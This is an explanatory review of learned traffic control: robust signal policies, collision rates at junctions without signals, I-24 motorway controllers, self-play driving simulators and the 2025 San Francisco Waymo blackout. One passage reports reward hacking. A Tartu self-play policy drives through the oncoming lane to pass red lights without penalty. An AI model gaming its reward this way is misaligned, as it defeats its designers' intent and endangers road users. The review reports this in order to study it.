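| MA2C | 203 | 149 | 49 | 47 |
| IQL-LR | 351 | 280 | 315 | 81 |
| PPO | 250 | 34 | 215 | 55 |

Every entry improves, but by very different amounts. MA2C had little left to gain in Monaco because it started strong there, which Pei and colleagues attribute to its agents also receiving their neighbours' recent action probabilities. IQL-LR, which uses linear formulas instead of neural networks, had the worst result in the study. On one Monaco pattern, its traffic averaged 0.38 m/s, much slower than walking, because a few roads connecting different parts of the road network had become bottlenecks. After the extra training, its worst average speed was 2.5 m/s.

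Some of the improvement may come from longer training. The original policies trained for a million steps, or about 760 episodes if each step is one five-second decision, and the retrained policies then had another 1,000 episodes. Pei and colleagues list longer training of the original policies as future work, along with a comparison against the adaptive signals that cities already use. The results show that learned signals can become much more robust to changes in demand, but without that comparison they don't show that a city would gain by installing them.

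### Junctions without signals

Robot vehicles could in principle do without traffic lights by agreeing among themselves who goes first. *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, 2025) simulated this in a network of 14 junctions with up to 7,897 vehicles. Some junctions kept fixed-time lights. At the others, robot vehicles within 30 metres used a shared learned policy to choose whether to stop or go. Their observations included the queue and delay on each lane and whether another vehicle occupied the area where paths cross. Human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead.

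The collision rate is the percentage of vehicles involved in at least one collision. Fan measured it over 100 simulated runs of 1,000 seconds each. In the table, "12 + 2" means 12 junctions without signals and two with them.

| Network | 20% robots | 40% robots | 60% robots | 80% robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 2 | 1.580 | 0.667 | 0.879 | 0.595 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.562 | 1.148 | 0.788 | 0.593 |
| 8 + 6 | 1.484 | 1.950 | 0.634 | 0.884 |
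| 6 + 8 | 3.138 | 2.162 | 1.266 | 0.754 |
| 4 + 10 | 3.140 | 3.390 | 2.480 | 1.060 |
| Baseline | 6.890 | 4.430 | 3.920 | 2.820 |

The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.595 per cent, for the network with ten junctions without signals and four with them. The paper's table lists 0.593 per cent for that network and 0.595 per cent for the one with twelve junctions without signals and two with them. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, since both rates amount to about 47 vehicles out of 7,897.

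Collisions do not fall as consistently as Fan reports when the number of junctions without signals grows. The networks with the most signals tend to have the most collisions, but the 8 + 6 network has the lowest rate at two of the four robot shares. Other changes also had mixed effects. Cutting traffic to 5,911 vehicles lowered most of the rates, but in the 8 + 6 network with 60 per cent robots the rate rose from 0.634 to 1.030. Turning all left turns into straight-ahead movements, which should remove conflicts, raised the rate in the 10 + 4 network at every robot share. The paper gives no measure of spread and does not compare repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

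Fan does not define the baseline, so its high rates are not evidence that learned vehicles outperform ordinary traffic lights. The reward, as printed, multiplies a collision score of −1 by a negative weight, which would reward collisions. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves the actual penalty unknown.

A simulated collision rate is not a forecast of a real one. In the best case in the table, about one vehicle in 170 is in a collision within 17 minutes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent ... Variable Speed Limit Control System* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports about 42 crashes a month on a 17-mile stretch of the I-24 motorway near Nashville, which carries some 160,000 vehicles a day, or roughly one crash per 114,000 vehicles. A motorway is not a city grid, and the count covers only crashes that visibly disrupted traffic, but these differences are unlikely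 to explain a gap of several hundred times.

Simulated collisions are more useful for comparing designs and finding bad ones. If a policy crashes often when every human driver obeys a simple formula, there is little reason to try it among real drivers. But a low crash rate in simulation is only weak evidence that a policy is ready for real traffic. The simulated human drivers in Fan's study never look at a phone or misjudge a gap, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The robot vehicles receive the state of the crossing area directly from the simulator, so a dirty camera or a van in the way cannot obscure their view. They also all share one policy, so the study cannot include conflicts between robot vehicles that have learned different conventions.

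Fan reports one collision rate for the whole network, without separating collisions by place or type, so it is unclear whether the junctions without signals were safer. Signals prevent crossing conflicts, but they also create queues, which can lead to rear-end collisions. If most of the simulated collisions were rear-end, the result would depend more on how the simulated drivers brake than on how well the robots negotiate. A count of collisions by junction and type would resolve this.

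### Learned control on a real motorway

Better-known evidence from real roads concerns a simpler task, smoothing stop-and-go waves. These waves form in dense traffic when small changes of speed grow as they pass from car to car. In November 2022, a group of universities put 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues on I-24 to smooth them. Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed* dates the test to 14 to 18 November. According to *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test*, the cars used various control algorithms, so the experiment did not test learned control alone.

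The learned controllers did not come from MARL either. The subtitle of *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), an article on the controllers in the test, refers to scaling up single-agent algorithms. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a controller they developed for this road. They replayed the recorded speed of a real car on I-24 and placed the learning car behind it, followed by 24 simulated human drivers. The reward penalised the fuel use of all 25 cars, strong acceleration and braking, and gaps that were too short or too long. The policy received the car's own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and delayed information about traffic further on. The controlled cars did not communicate with one another.

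Fixed rules limited what the policy could do. It could request an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². If the gap became too long, the car had to speed up, and if the estimated time to a collision fell to six seconds or less, the car braked at 3 m/s² whatever the policy requested. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic:

$$T = \frac{h}{v\left(1 + \tfrac{4}{30}\right) + 1 - v_{\text{lead}}},$$

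where $h$ is the gap in metres, $v$ is the car's speed and $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the speed of the car ahead, both in metres per second. When the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the rule treats $T$ as infinite. At 30 m/s for both cars, the bottom of the fraction is 5, so braking starts when the gap shrinks to 30 metres.

That is enough for ordinary waves but not for an emergency. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s, it stops within about 56 metres. The controlled car, braking at 3 m/s², needs 150 metres, so a gap of 30 metres is too short. Something else, such as the driver or a separate emergency brake, has to prevent the crash. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the organisers of the 2022 test trained more than 150 drivers and sent them out on two fixed routes, past almost 300 roadside cameras. The version of the controller in the cars may also have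 differed. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) explains that some car models accepted direct requests for acceleration or torque, while others let the software change only the settings of the factory cruise control.

In simulation, with one controlled car in 25, Lichtlé and colleagues cut fuel use by more than 15 per cent on recordings with many waves. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars in the road test. Cars can also smooth traffic without learned controllers. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), one car with a hand-designed controller halved the variance of speeds over the 1.4 kilometres behind it, compared with the traffic ahead.

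Smoother traffic may well be safer, but the test was too small to measure crashes. If each of the 100 cars had driven the route ten times a day for five days, they would be expected to have about 0.04 crashes at I-24's usual rate, so a week without a crash would be almost no evidence of safety.

Since March 2024, a MARL system of 67 learned controllers has set the variable speed limits on the same road, along Zhang and colleagues' 17-mile stretch. The researchers trained eight agents in simulation, then copied their shared policy to every sign. Each agent observes nearby traffic and chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph. The agents decide in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, and each knows the choice of the agent ahead of it. They therefore don't have to guess each other's actions, unlike the two cars at the junction.

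As with traffic lights, the hard rules lie outside the policy. A mask prevents the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 mph between one sign and the next. Further checks keep limits close to the actual speed of traffic and below the legal maximum, and prevent needless rises between two lower limits. Over six months, these checks left the policy's choice unchanged 81 per cent of the time westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. Most corrections occurred because the policy was trained on a road with a 70 mph maximum, but several signs stand where the maximum is lower. Excluding those signs, the figure is about 98 per cent in both directions.

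The researchers also checked how often a sign showed 30 mph when drivers were about to meet traffic slower than that. The system gave the right warning 98 per cent of the time according to the roadside sensors that feed it, but 88.6 per cent of the time according to detailed camera data. The lower figure is still well above the 74.4 per cent of the earlier rule-based system. However, the share of missed warnings was nearly six times as high as the system's own sensors indicated, which is a good reason to test a controller with data it does not use itself.

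The effect on crashes is less certain. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after. Where and when the signs showed reduced limits, or would have, crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month (14 per cent). At other places and times they rose from 23.6 to 26.5 (12 per cent). The paper's headline reduction of 26 per cent appears to be the sum of these two percentages. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. These figures are encouraging for variable speed limits, but the rule-based system ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months, so they are weak evidence about the learned policy.

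## Cars trained by driving among copies of themselves

The robot vehicles in Fan's simulation all shared one policy, so they never encountered a robot that behaved differently. Self-play trains a car the same way, in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself. It needs no recordings of human drivers and no hand-written model of how other cars behave. It has produced some of the best results on simulated driving tests, but it can also produce cars that depend on other drivers to give way.

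### How self-play works

The best-known example is Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once. Each is a road map with one to 150 agents, which have random starting points and destinations. A single neural network controls all the agents, which include cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

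Identical drivers would make monotonous traffic, so the simulator gives each agent a random size and a random reward. The reward adds up terms for reaching goals, collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, harsh acceleration and position in the lane. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for most of these terms. The collision term, for example, is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,|v|),$$

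where $v$ is the agent's speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. In a crash at 10 m/s, an agent with $\alpha = 0$ loses 1 point, which is what it gains by reaching a goal. An agent with $\alpha = 3$ loses 4 points, so it has more reason to drive carefully. Some of the resulting drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic.

At each step, the network receives an agent's observation and that agent's own weights, and chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. The observation includes the size, position and velocity of up to 20 nearby agents, but not their destinations or weights, so a car approaching a junction has no direct information about whether the other driver is cautious or reckless.

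Every 128 steps, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that changes a policy in small steps, updates the shared network using all the agents' experience. Most of that experience is routine, such as driving straight along an empty lane. The algorithm therefore estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic predicted, and discards actions whose advantage is close to zero, about 80 per cent of the data. Every car then receives the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

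*TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. Self-play also gives the cars practice in recovering from mistakes. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows two trained planners starting near the edge of a road. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained to imitate human drivers drifts off the road. This is a single example, but practice is a plausible explanation for the difference, since skilled human drivers seldom get into such positions and recordings of their driving therefore contain few recoveries.

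### Three million kilometres between incidents

A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000.

The finished policy beat earlier systems on three benchmarks without using the benchmarks' recordings of human driving. In CARLA, a simulator with scripted traffic and hazards, it scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes. The best earlier system scored between 83 and 92 when the same researchers ran it. On nuPlan, which is based on recordings of real traffic, the policy scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the previous best. On Waymax, which uses recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, it scored 99.2, compared with at most 94.3 for earlier systems.

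The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In nearly all the others, another car hit the one the policy was driving, or a collision was already under way when the scenario began.

In the versions of nuPlan and Waymax used here, the other cars are controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, the car-following formula from Fan's study. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the policy as driving among human drivers. The recordings supply the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths. Cars that follow the formula brake for whatever is ahead of them, so they will often make room for a car that pushes in, which human drivers do less reliably.

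The figure of 3 million kilometres comes from a separate test in which 50 copies of the policy drove among one another. On average, a car drove more than 3 million kilometres before it collided with something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres for a narrower group in San Francisco.

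The test was much easier than driving on a real street, and easier than training. Every agent had the maximum collision weight, so there were no reckless drivers. The researchers removed the random disturbances from the vehicles' movements and replaced the erratic traffic lights used in training with ordinary ones. They let the cars make 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians. The cars averaged about 20 km/h, if the paper's figures for distance and driving time (17.5 years) are both correct.

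The test shows that the policy coordinates extremely well with careful copies of itself over a large road network, but not how far the same car would get among people. Even in training, the other road users were less varied than their names suggest. *SHRED* (2026) points out that all Gigaflow agents follow the same equations of motion, so a Gigaflow pedestrian moves essentially like a very small car. *SHRED* also trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, but gives each type its own way of moving and its own reward.

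### A smaller version on a real city map

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming eventually to run a real car in their city. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, they trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode places 32 agents in a square 200 metres wide, along with stationary vehicles and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. Most reward weights vary randomly between agents, as in Gigaflow.

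They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One is a Deep Sets network, which resembles Gigaflow's and gathered 630 years of driving experience. The other is a Transformer, which relates every observed object to every other. It runs more slowly and gathered 57 years of experience in a similar training time.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
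|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The Tartu policies were less dangerous than their CARLA scores suggest. Across all three sets of routes, the Transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. The Transformer lost points mainly for unfinished routes, red lights and stop signs. Gigaflow also had the advantage of having trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps. On Waymax, where neither had trained on the maps, the Transformer still collided in 2.2 per cent of scenarios, about five times as often as Gigaflow.

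Many of the traffic violations reflect differences between the two simulators. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 cases in which the Transformer ran a red light. In about 84 per cent, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which is a violation in CARLA but not in the Tartu simulator. They also watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of these, the car had nobody to give way to, and in another 24 per cent it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14 per cent, about 16 cases, were dangerous.

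The other red-light violations, about 18 cases, came from a gap in the Tartu simulator's penalty for running a red light. In the simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and an agent loses points if it touches the line. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to move into that lane, go round the end of the line and drive through the junction on red without a penalty. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Gigaflow's policy rarely ran red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward treated them in much the same way.

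The Tartu policies also got stuck in 17 per cent of the CARLA scenarios. Sometimes the car stopped halfway round a tight bend. In other cases it pulled out to pass a vehicle while another car was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved. The oncoming car followed CARLA's script and did nothing to resolve the deadlock. In training, it would have been another copy, which could have learned to make room.

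### Counting on the other driver to brake

Tests on the Tartu map show more directly how the policy relies on its partners. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. The two cars would collide if neither changed speed. The Transformer controlled both cars and none collided, though 63 encounters are too few to rule out a collision rate of a few per cent.

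The car on the main road had the right of way, but it yielded in 59 per cent of the 63 encounters. When the researchers hid the give-way line from the policy, the order changed in only one encounter. Which car went first must have depended on something else, perhaps the cars' positions and speeds, and this worked because both cars used the same policy. The reward included nothing for giving way at the line, so it did not encourage the legal order.

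This is a convention like those in the example of two training runs at one junction, except that the strangers who do not share it are human drivers. To see how training can lead to it, suppose that going first is worth 0.01 points to the side-road car and that a crash costs it 1 point. If the main-road car brakes with probability $q$, pulling out earns on average

$$0.01\,q - (1 - q),$$

which is positive when $q$ is above about 0.99. Among copies that brake 999 times in 1,000, pulling out is worthwhile. Among human drivers who expect the right of way and brake in time only nine times in ten, the same habit causes a crash on every tenth attempt.

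Training strengthens the habit because each group of cars adapts to the other. Once side-road cars start to pull out, main-road cars that don't brake crash and lose reward, so they learn to brake. That makes pulling out safer, so more side-road cars do it. The copies can settle into an equilibrium that works badly around human drivers, who may not brake.

Random reward weights should reduce the problem, since they add less careful drivers to the traffic, but the Tartu results suggest that this helps only up to a point. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved a car with a collision weight below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a car loses less than 0.2 points for a crash at 10 m/s and gains 0.25 for reaching a waypoint. Only about 19 per cent of random pairs of cars include one of these careless drivers, so such pairs crashed about four times as often as other pairs. The other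 driver's weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that this may be because one driver has a limited ability to avoid a collision, and they list relying too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation among their policies' failures.

The same explanation fits the policy's treatment of pedestrians, as it seems to yield mainly to those who will not stop for the car. Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator never adjust to traffic, so a car cannot learn to drive as if they will stop. In 64 tests with a pedestrian walking over a crossing, the car let the pedestrian go first 85 per cent of the time, usually by passing behind, and drove across in front of them in the other 15 per cent. When the pedestrian stood waiting at the kerb, the car stopped only 39 per cent of the time.

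Cusumano-Towner and colleagues anticipated the problem and made some agents erratic, because they wanted a defensive driver that "does not require cooperation" from others. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. These agents get no warning of their own lapses, and the algorithm does not learn from their trajectories, so the lapses affect training only through the other cars that must cope with them. Sisask and colleagues do not list such drivers among the features of their simulator. The erratic agents may be one reason Gigaflow did better, but the two projects also differ in maps, network size and amount of training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

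### Anchoring to human drivers

Self-play may settle on driving habits that people do not share, and an obvious remedy is to add information about how people drive. Wang and colleagues, whose simulated cars learned to drive in new cities, call human-like behaviour a key challenge for self-play. They and several other groups train the policy for its task while penalising departures from a model of human driving.

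Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data this takes in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first trained an anchor, a policy that imitates recorded human drivers. They then trained a second policy by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. An added penalty keeps this policy close to the anchor:

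$$\lambda \sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log \frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

Here $\tau(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the anchor takes action $a$ after observation $o$, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the same probability under the new policy, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two policies are identical, and large when the new policy almost never does what the anchor usually does. Suppose the anchor waits at a junction 90 per cent of the time and goes 10 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, a policy that waits half the time has a penalty of 0.37, and one that waits only 10 per cent of the time has a penalty of 1.76. Self-play can still move the policy away from the anchor, but only if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty.

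The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 scenarios from Waymo's recordings, once among copies of itself and once among recorded human traffic. Recorded cars cannot react to the test car and sometimes drive into it, so the table's figures for human traffic include only collisions that the test car caused.

| Human driving data | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions in human traffic | Trips off the road in human traffic |
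|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The crashes also became milder. The share in which the impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely, was 23.3 per cent for the unanchored policy and 2.0 per cent for the anchored one. With both changes, severe crashes became about 40 times rarer, although the anchored policy had so few that this ratio is very uncertain.

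With half an hour of human data, the car had fewer collisions but left the road more than twice as often, which the headline figures do not show. The share of trips in human traffic that reached the goal without any collision or off-road event was therefore almost the same, at 96.7 per cent without human data and 96.8 per cent with it. Even so, hitting another vehicle may well be worse than hitting a kerb.

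It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from sharing human conventions. Anchored cars kept longer gaps and yielded more at junctions, but they drove much more slowly. Their episodes lasted 64 steps on average, compared with 38 for unanchored cars. The unanchored cars rushed because the discount factor makes an early arrival worth more. Slower cars have more time to react and hit things less hard, so a simple penalty for speeding might have given some of the same benefit.

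Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that results with recorded traffic may not carry over to real roads. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the anchored policies' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent, although some of those collisions were almost impossible to avoid.

In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) used a much stronger anchor, a large model of human driving that sees the whole scene, while each simulated car sees only its surroundings. The cars get extra reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability, and a penalty when their overall choice of actions differs from the model's. On Waymo's measure of realism, where higher is better, plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and *SPACeR* 0.741. Human-regularised PPO is an earlier method from Cornelisse and Vinitsky that anchors to a simple imitation policy. The gap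 was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, with 0.648 for plain self-play, 0.668 for human-regularised PPO and 0.729 for *SPACeR*.

The measure assesses realism, not safety, by comparing simulated behaviour with what the recorded road users did. It can therefore penalise a car for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park. If sensor errors make two recorded cars appear to overlap, it even gives a better score to simulated cars that collide. Chang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their main aim was to create realistic traffic for testing other driving systems, and the measure suits that purpose better.

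*TerraZero* argues against anchoring on the grounds that imitation ties a policy to recorded behaviour and stops it from finding better ways to drive. The results so far suggest that this constraint is fairly weak. The anchored policies of Cornelisse and colleagues did much better than their anchors, and *SPACeR* scored 0.732 even with a weak reference model that scored 0.636.

### Other partners, more training and explicit rules

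A car can also score well without self-play. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains a single car among recorded road users and vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model. This car scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test where Gigaflow scored 93.8. Xiaomi's engineers also tried self-play, letting the policy control some of the surrounding vehicles during training, and found only a small benefit on nuPlan.

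They blame the benchmark, saying that because its traffic also follows the Intelligent Driver Model, it does not reward skill in more natural interactions. They use self-play for the version meant for real roads because, they argue, its traffic responds to the car more as real drivers do. The argument is reasonable, but the nuPlan comparison cannot confirm it.

An experiment by Cornelisse and colleagues supports the idea that a policy does best in the kind of traffic it trained in. They trained some cars among recorded human drivers, without self-play. In recorded traffic, these cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenarios, a lower rate than any policy in the table above. The rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent when the cars drove among copies of themselves, so a good score in one kind of traffic is weak evidence of how a policy will do in another.

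More training is another possible remedy. In one of Gigaflow's tests, an obstruction forces several lanes of cars to merge into one. After a billion training steps, where one step is one decision by one agent, the cars avoided collisions but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, all the cars got through. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights, took a trillion steps. The Tartu policies were trained on far less experience than Gigaflow's, and Sisask and colleagues suggest longer training and larger networks as one way to improve them.

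However, copies controlled every car in both merging tests, so the results show better coordination among copies but do not measure how well the cars would merge with other drivers. In the Tartu study, the Deep Sets network had 11 times as much training experience as the Transformer, yet it collided with other vehicles more often on all three sets of CARLA routes. The two networks also differ in design, so this does not prove that experience is unimportant, but it does not support the idea that more experience alone will make the cars safe.

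The remaining approach is to put the traffic rules into the reward, which looks straightforward for some rules. Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would make the detour through the oncoming lane pointless. Another penalty could cover driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. But each new term can have its own loophole, and Cornelisse and colleagues criticise Gigaflow's nine separately tuned reward terms as laborious and brittle.

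Yielding is harder to define as a rule because whether a car has yielded properly depends on what the other driver would have done. Stopping at the line is neither necessary nor sufficient. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm for detecting whether a car yielded, so they suggest learning this behaviour from human data.

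## The Waymo fleet in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

In self-play, every simulated car is a copy of one policy. Similarly, many cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same driving system on the same streets. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Some were waiting for a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. One stopped car would have been a nuisance, but that evening the stopped Waymo cars held up buses, a fire crew and an ambulance.

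The blackout is an example of common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes several agents fail together. It is not evidence about any MARL algorithm. Waymo's driving system is partly learned, but nothing in the company's accounts of the blackout suggests that it trained the cars as a cooperating team. A fleet trained with MARL would still face the same risk if its cars shared software and support staff.

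### From the fire to the suspension of service

The utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, says the main outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some traffic lights were already dark at noon.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote assistance, a team that answers such requests but does not drive the cars, and waits at the junction until someone replies.

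Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. But according to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. The city's transport agency, the SFMTA, reports in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that the first firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic to let other crews in. This was more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the surge cannot explain it.

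At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars to its depots because some of its facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and cars began to wait longer for replies. A stopped Waymo car then caused a 40-minute delay for an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Another car completely blocked a street near a fire, although the city had sent robotaxi companies two messages to avoid the area. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

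The suspension did not clear the streets at once. The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and the busiest period was from 6 to 8 p.m. In seven of these, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The agency believes the true numbers were higher, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo's managers told the hearing they had not cancelled trips in progress because their protocol is to get passengers to their destinations. They had also relied on the utility's estimates of when power would return, which were too optimistic. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

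Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo had a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called five times during another emergency without getting effective help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) recounts that in December, Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive.

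### What the numbers show

Waymo at first declined to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It later disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop that a car cannot end without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest. The county's transportation authority reports at least 63 retrievals (SFCTA, 2026). In its summary of the hearing, the authority also mistakes stops for cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

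Waymo reported in a 23 December statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. If each of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more had been at a different dark signal, they would have affected up to 23 per cent of the crossings. The true share is lower, because the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers. Waymo's claim that its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully is therefore plausible.

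However, a high success rate doesn't rule out serious disruption, because one car stopped in the wrong place can block a street. The disruption also depends on how long each car stood still. Waymo's figures treat a two-minute stop and an hour-long stop the same, and at the hearing its representatives declined to disclose how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why a fixed staff falls behind

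Waymo attributes the delays to a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen to a team with plenty of staff on an ordinary day. Suppose ten assistants each take one minute to answer a request, and each of 800 cars sends one request a day. If the requests are spread evenly over 24 hours, one arrives every 1.8 minutes, which a single assistant could handle.

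Now suppose a blackout triggers all 800 requests within 20 minutes. Requests arrive at a rate of $\lambda = 40$ a minute, while the ten assistants can answer $\mu = 10$ a minute. After 20 minutes, the number of cars still waiting is

$$Q = (\lambda - \mu)\,t = (40 - 10) \times 20 = 600,$$

and the last car in the queue waits another $Q/\mu = 60$ minutes. The number of requests is the same as on a normal day, and only their timing has changed.

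If half as many cars ask for help, the longest wait falls from 60 minutes to 20, and doubling the staff has the same effect. If only a quarter of the cars ask, no queue forms. A fleet can therefore grow for years without visible trouble while the spare capacity for a sudden event shrinks. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and is now adapting them to its current scale.

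The example has one assistant for every 80 cars, but Waymo actually has more assistants per car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If 70 were also on duty during the blackout and all of them worked only on San Francisco, there would have been one for every 12 cars in the affected area. The time it takes to answer a real request is not public, so these figures cannot reproduce the actual delays.

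Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate here, because the rule that makes a car ask for confirmation and wait is part of its software and determines how much work reaches the staff.

### Robotaxis blocking robotaxis

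A waiting car can block the cars behind it, including other robotaxis, though the example assumes that it affects nobody else. Smith points to images from the blackout that seem to show this happening (*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post on the site of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society). Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

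Suppose car A is waiting at a dark signal with cars B and C behind it, and all three have asked for confirmation. If the assistants answer B and C first, neither can move until A does. By the time A gets its reply and leaves, the junction may have changed so much that B and C have to ask again. Answering A first would have avoided this wasted work. Smith suggests that poor management of requests can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

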